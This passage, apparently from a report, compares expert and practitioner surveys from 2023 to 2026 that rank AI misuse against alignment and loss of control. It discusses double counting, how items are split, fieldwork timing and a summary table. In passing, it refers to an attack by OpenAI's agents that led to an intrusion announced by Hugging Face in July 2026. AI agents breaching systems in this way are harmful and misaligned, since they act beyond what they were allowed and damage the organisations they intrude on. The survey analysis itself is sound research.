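In the third row, alignment comes first only if correcting for double counting lowers its figure by less than 1.4 points. Other subjects could also come first if their related categories were merged. Public misunderstanding, hype, experts' misunderstanding and treating AI as human add up to as much as 12.6 per cent. The fairest comparison between misuse and alignment merges the related categories within each. Misuse then leads clearly, though its figure includes some careless use.

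The Delphi study has the same problem. Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to choose three top concerns, and listed weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent) separately from deliberate disinformation and surveillance (22.1 per cent). An item that covered both would have got between 26.8 and 48.9 per cent, depending on how many experts chose both. This helps explain why 72 per cent of the national security practitioners, who also chose three, picked adversarial misuse, an item broader than either of these.

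Splitting a subject into several items hurts its ranking most when respondents can name only a few dangers. If they rate each item separately, splitting may even help, because the most popular part can reach the top without the others. In the research-funding survey, experts rated access control much higher for importance than robustness to small changes in the input. A single item called "AI security" would probably have ranked between them. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that applied security measures "featured prominently", which is true of the best-rated ones, but several others are in the bottom half of the list.

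### Before and after July 2026

In order of fieldwork, the main studies fall before or after the news about OpenAI's agents as follows:

- **2023:** the survey of laboratory practices (spring), AI Impacts (October), the Millennium Project (November and December)
- **2024:** O’Donovan and colleagues (June and July), AI Impacts again (December)
- **2024–25:** the research-funding survey (December to March)
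- **2025:** the Delphi study (September to November)
- **2025–26:** McKinsey's survey on trust (December and January), Elon University (December to February)
- **2026, before the news:** the summit on existential risk (February), the forecasting panel and McKinsey's larger survey (May and June), the national security survey (30 April to 15 July)
- **2026, after the news:** Cybernews (October)

The national security survey came closest in time to the agents' attack, closing two days after the attack ended and one day before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Some practitioners may have been answering questions about loss of control during the attack without knowing about it.

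Only the Cybernews survey of 103 researchers was done after the breach. Misuse and misaligned AI both got much larger shares in it than in the earlier survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, mostly because Cybernews used a few broad categories. Misuse leads misalignment by 1.9 to 1 in the Cybernews survey, and by about 1.7 to 1 in the earlier one when the narrower categories for each subject are merged. The surveys therefore show no sign that the breach shifted researchers' priorities from misuse towards misalignment, though 103 people are too few to rule it out.

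The period a question covers also matters. Cybernews asked about the next ten years and the Delphi team about the next five, while O'Donovan and colleagues set no limit. An expert who expects loss of control in eight years could name it to Cybernews but leave it out of the Delphi answers. Asking similar people an old question again, as the World Economic Forum does every year, would be a better test of the breach's effect.

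### The main studies side by side

Each study had its own list, so a place in one row can't be compared directly with a place in another.

| Study and date | Respondents | Question | Top item | Security or misuse | Alignment or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Project, Nov–Dec 2023 | 229 experts and others | How important is each of 41 rules for AGI? | An off-switch that AGI can't disable | No unauthorised use or changes: 3rd | Proof of alignment: 22nd |
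| O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 3,718 AI researchers | What one thing worries you most? | Malicious use (10.6%) | 1st | Alignment and control: joint 9th |
| O'Brien and colleagues, Dec 2024–Mar 2025 | 53 safety and security experts | Which research is important and would progress with $10 million? | Forecasting new abilities | Weapons-knowledge tests: 2nd; multi-agent security: 8th | Deception tests: 3rd; simplified misaligned models: 22nd |
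| Saeri and colleagues, Sept–Nov 2025 | 272 AI risk experts | Which three of 24 risks concern you most? | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) | 1st | AI pursuing its own goals: below 5th |
| McKinsey, Dec 2025–Jan 2026 | About 500 organisations | Which of 15 risks are relevant to you? | Inaccuracy (74%) | Cybersecurity: 2nd (72%) | Not listed; unintended actions: 44% |
| Summit on existential risk, Feb 2026 | 59 attendees | Should each danger get more or fewer resources? | People using AI to seize power | 1st, as misuse by the powerful | Slightly fewer resources, on average |
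| RAND and Irregular, published July 2026 | 14 security specialists | How important is each of 68 security projects? | Deterring theft and sabotage by states | All items | Alignment training excluded; agent permissions: 3rd |
| Institute for Security and Technology, Apr–July 2026 | 111 US security practitioners | What are the three top threats to national security? | Adversarial misuse (72%) | 1st | A third expect loss of control within ten years |
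| Cybernews, Oct 2026 | 103 AI researchers | What is the greatest risk of the next ten years? | Human misuse (37.9%) | 1st | Misaligned AI: 20.4% |
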